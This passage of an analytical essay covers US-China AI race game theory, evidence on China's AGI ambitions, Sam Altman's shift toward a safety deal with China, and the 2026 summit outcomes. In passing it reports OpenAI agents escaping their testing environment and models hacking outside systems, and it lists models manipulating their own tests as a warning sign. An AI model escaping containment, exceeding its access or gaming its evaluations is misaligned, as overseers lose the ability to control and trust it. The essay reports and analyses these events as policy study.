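| A races, B holds back | 8.8, −0.8 | 4, −4 |
| A holds back, B races | −0.8, 8.8 | −4, 4 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

With a 4% risk, racing is A's best choice whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 8.8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and loses 0.8 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, though both would get 6 by holding back. A treaty would hold only if cheating carried a penalty of more than 2.8.

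With a 20% risk, A does better by holding back if B does, scoring 6 instead of 4. But if B races, A should race too, since 0 is better than −4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk rises above about 13%, the level at which racing alone gives A the same score as mutual restraint.

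Checking compliance matters because A's decision depends on how sure it is that B will hold back. At a 20% risk, A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. At a 30% risk, it needs to be only about 41% sure. Inspections therefore do not have to be perfect, and they can be less reliable as the danger grows, as Katzke and Futerman argue. They think satellites could spot the very large data centers that a superintelligence project would need, though they admit that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

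The same table shows why defenders of a lead are hard to persuade. Suppose A considers domination by B as bad as losing control and scores it −20 instead of 0. At a 20% risk, A must now be about 86% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. If B's leaders believe the risk is only 4%, they will race whatever A does. A treaty needs both governments to take the danger seriously, and Katzke and Futerman assume that they do.

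The example favors racing in one respect, by leaving out the added danger if a second racer makes everyone more careless. Under the original payoffs, if the risk is 20% when B races alone and would exceed 36% if A joined, A should hold back.

In their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered a borderline case in which a country scores 3 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. They wrote that racing was then no longer the dominant strategy, but with these scores racing still never scores lower than holding back. Their case for restraint depends on their further claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race.

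### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. But he thought it plausible that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

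China's AI+ plan is evidence for his view. According to Transformer, the plan is the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its urgent priorities are economic growth and the problems of an aging population. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China does say it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and exploring paths is much less than a crash program. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would probably require.

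Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. In their view, the real race was between American companies.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng: "Our destination is AGI." The head of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's ultimate goal while committing about $52 billion over three years to computing infrastructure. These companies can also build good models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves wrote that all three had set the global standard for open-source performance.

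Chinese companies spent much less than their American rivals. Alibaba committed about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China announced about $28 billion a year in support for AI, but spread it across robotics, new materials and other industries. ChinaTalk judged that the skeptics had the better case, especially about the government, and warned that this could change.

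Low spending could mean that China does not want to race, or only that it lacks chips, since American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. ChinaTalk's skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but had scattered them among small ones. That suggests a lack of urgency. A secret project is still possible, though it would be hard to hide at the necessary scale.

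These sources are also less independent than they look. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and both papers by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on his work.

Judged by government plans, the United States was not clearly racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with racing against it. It makes more sense to compare companies. Both countries have firms that want AGI, and the American ones spend far more. This is consistent with Altman's weaker claim that China wants to lead the world in AI, but it undermines the idea that the United States has to put speed ahead of caution because Beijing is racing toward AGI.

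### Does the rhetoric harm cooperation?

If each country's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do, claiming that China will race no matter what could help cause China to race. This is plausible, but it is harder to show that it has happened.

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer's report on Sacks's visit, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

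The remark deserves some weight, because someone involved in that debate may well know which arguments work in it. But it is secondhand testimony from one unnamed person, and it includes no example of a rule that China dropped or a meeting that it canceled. It also concerns an official American plan, so it cannot show that Altman's op-ed had the same effect. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for AI governance that called for global solidarity on safety. Race rhetoric evidently did not stop Beijing from proposing cooperation, though such proposals are easy to make.

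Some people in Washington have used the rivalry with China to attack those who want to cooperate on AI. In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, accused lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But Transformer also noted reports that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

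Policies may have damaged cooperation more than rhetoric did. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Some American experts also blame export controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance. Race framing may have contributed to these decisions, but so may ordinary worries about espionage, military technology and Taiwan. Better evidence that the framing did harm would be Chinese officials citing American rhetoric as they abandoned a safety measure, or a Chinese AGI program that began in response to that rhetoric.

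## Altman's call for an agreement with China in 2026

By September 2026, Altman himself was asking for cooperation with China, though framing AI as a race may have damaged such cooperation. Two months earlier, observers still associated him with the op-ed's position.

In July The Next Web compared Altman's case for democratic AI with the views of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Both men saw authoritarian governments as the threat, but Altman wanted American AI to reach friendly countries before a rival's did, while Amodei wanted to limit China's access to the best chips. Amodei had written in 2025 that only "well-enforced export controls" could stop China from getting millions of them, and that DeepSeek's cheaply trained model was no reason to loosen the rules. The comparison relied on the op-ed and Altman's later appearances before Congress, so it is better evidence of what he was known for in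 July than of what he thought at the time.

The same month, employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for international means to slow AI development. President Trump, by contrast, told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) quoted the remark as an example of dangerous zero-sum rhetoric.

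On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

### The one-page deal

Three days later, Fortune interviewed Altman. According to Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, the interviewer asked whether slowing down for safety extended to competition with China. Altman answered that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would share the Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree on "something that should be easy to agree to", namely that neither country may take more than a certain level of risk in developing AI.

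He proposed that the two countries set rules on development, testing and monitoring that developers would have to satisfy "before anyone proceeds". Both governments, or an international body, would check that each side obeyed the rules and that neither country was "running away" with too much power.

Altman said of an agreement with China, "I don't think this is hard," and described it as "like a one-page document", as quoted in The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). He thought it could be short because the two countries' fears overlap. Each worries that the other will get superintelligence first, and neither should accept "loss-of-control risk in the race to beat the other country". The agreement would have to limit that risk without putting either side at a disadvantage.

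A one-page agreement could state a principle, but it is probably too short to settle which tests count, who may inspect a laboratory and what happens to a country that cheats. Altman's two fears also call for different rules. Testing standards address loss of control, but preventing one country from getting far ahead would require restraining the leader, which Altman believed was the United States. He did not say how much of its lead the United States should give up, and in the 2024 op-ed he had wanted to protect all of it.

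Altman gave Vanity Fair an interview the same day. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted any standards shared with China to include a way to check compliance. He also said that AI companies would need exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, before they could discuss slowing down together.

On 12 September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. But he also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese state media denounced his proposed slowdown as a ploy to hold the country back. Trump also rejected the proposal, saying "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way.

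### Standards led by the United States

OpenAI set out its own proposal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September, days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. The company asked for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and for common measurements and incident reports. One heading was "The United States should lead", and OpenAI wanted the US government to work with other countries through existing bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help build their successors.

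In the same post, OpenAI listed building "an automated AI researcher" as part of its first goal, along with finding ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement loop. It was asking for standards on work it intended to continue, much as aircraft makers want aviation standards. This helps explain why OpenAI had in mind an agreement on standards, which might let the work continue. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have conflicted with its main research plan. When Fortune asked Altman whether such a ban would be enough, he said it probably would not be.

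Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to define the standards. The question is a good one because Altman had just described the two countries overseeing each other, and OpenAI now wanted the United States in charge. The two proposals would be compatible if American officials drafted the technical tests and then negotiated over them with China. But China had an alternative in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which it had founded with 28 other countries in July.

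OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, spoke more modestly the next day. She was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and called communication between them a "starting place", according to *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI since May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in September, and for a joint working group of technical experts. After many delays, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had to fit AI into a meeting about trade and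 other matters.

Late on 25 September, the White House announced the results of Xi's visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

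China's foreign ministry also announced the channel and the November dialogue, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The AP saw no major breakthroughs at the summit but reported that some experts considered the steps important. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

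This is far less than Altman asked for. The governments announced no shared standards, tests or oversight, and a hotline mainly helps once something has gone wrong. Altman attended the state dinner for Xi but said he was not present for the substantive talks.

### The Trump AI accord and the Paris Call

Four days after the fact sheet, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and China had no part in the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but for now the companies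 police themselves.

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down these calls despite the progress at the summit. That leaves the new dialogue in an odd position, since safety is its most obvious topic.

Altman told Vanity Fair the same day that the accord was "a good start" and "much better than nothing", but that more would be needed over time. He conceded that in some sense it "has no real power", but expected social pressure to give it some force because people could point to it when a company fell short. In another October interview, with Politico, he discussed American leadership and sharing AI's benefits.

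On 9 November OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with nine other companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI was evidently willing to join an international effort that Washington did not lead, though this one required little of the company.

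### From the op-ed to the interview

| | July 2024 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Authoritarian governments take the lead | People lose control of AI, or one country gains too much power |
| Goal | A US-led coalition prevails | Neither country takes too much risk or runs away with the technology |
| China's part | Dialogue on unspecified subjects | Shared standards, with each side's compliance checked |
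| Rules for developers | None that would bind them right away | Requirements to meet "before anyone proceeds" |
| International body | Several models, none chosen | Oversight by both countries or an international body |
| American role | Leads the coalition | Leads work on global standards |

The biggest changes are in the first two rows. In 2026, Altman gave loss of control, which the op-ed did not mention, as one of his two main reasons for a deal. He also stopped treating an American victory as the only acceptable outcome, at least when he talked about China.

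The fourth proposal in Altman's 2024 op-ed had already called for dialogue with China and suggested models for an international body. In 2026 he specified what the dialogue should cover. His 2026 proposal is closer to the inspections and safety tests he proposed in 2023 than to anything he wrote in 2024. It also reverses the opposition to mandatory vetting that he expressed to senators in May 2025.

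OpenAI's September post still has the United States leading the work on standards, much as the op-ed had it leading the coalition that would write the norms.

### Will distrust prevent a deal?

The Economist's article, published just before the summit, responded directly to Altman's claim that a deal would be easy. China has long avoided negotiating with the United States in areas where it thinks it is behind, and it suspects talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. Chinese officials see the United States as the main source of danger from AI. American officials doubt Chinese negotiators have the authority to depart from their prepared remarks, and they allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks.

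This got worse on September 8th, when the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American AI models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry said the practice was standard in the industry and threatened to retaliate against any penalties. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles from the summit, and thought concrete joint steps might require "some accident or crisis".

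He was slightly too pessimistic, because the governments did agree on the incident channel. But a channel requires very little trust when each side can decide what to report. An agreement that let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI, or American ones into DeepSeek, would be a much harder test of The Economist's argument.

The best reply came five days before the article, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepted that the distrust would last but denied that it ruled out an agreement. She proposed that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. If they showed danger outpacing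 safeguards, each country would slow or pause specified work. Verification would only need to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying was the better choice.

This is more practical than Altman's sketch, but some signs are harder to see than others. A rival might notice a huge new data center, but it would have much more trouble finding out how much research AI does inside a company, or whether a model tried to fool its testers. Wagman acknowledged that Amodei's proposal to place evaluators within companies would not solve the problem between countries.

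In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) proposed a more modest goal. She argued that each side should learn enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness, and that the talks should stay separate from economic competition. The same two officials prepared the summit's talks on both AI and trade, so the summit achieved the first part at best.

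The two countries may be closer to agreeing on rules for AI than to trusting each other. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, recently said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. OpenAI also wants humans to stay involved. After OpenAI revealed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

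### Why Altman changed course

Critics of the op-ed such as Zvi Mowshowitz can say that Altman adopted their view, since he now proposed the cooperation between countries that they had found missing. A defender can reply that the governments have agreed only to talk, so a binding deal may still be unachievable. But Altman had written that there was no third option, which contradicts his later claim that such an option would be easy to agree to. Loss of control was also not a new worry for him.

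Supporters of a democratic lead instead argue that American strength brought China to the table. The United States did have about seven times China's computing power, by one estimate that The Economist cited. But the same article contains evidence against this explanation. China had often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to its government said it might no longer feel the need to, because Chinese companies had released a run of impressive models since April. If he is right, China became easier to talk to as it caught up, which is the opposite of Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would bargain from weakness.

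The third explanation is that the new position suits OpenAI as well as the old one did. After its agents escaped, the company needed to show that it took safety seriously. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A treaty with China would put much of the burden on governments and might take years, during which OpenAI could keep building. It would also spare the company from slowing down while Chinese competitors did not.

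There is some evidence on the other side. Altman said OpenAI had recently paused a training run because it needed more progress on alignment and on ways to monitor its models. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made both decisions without waiting for China, even though they had drawbacks for the company.
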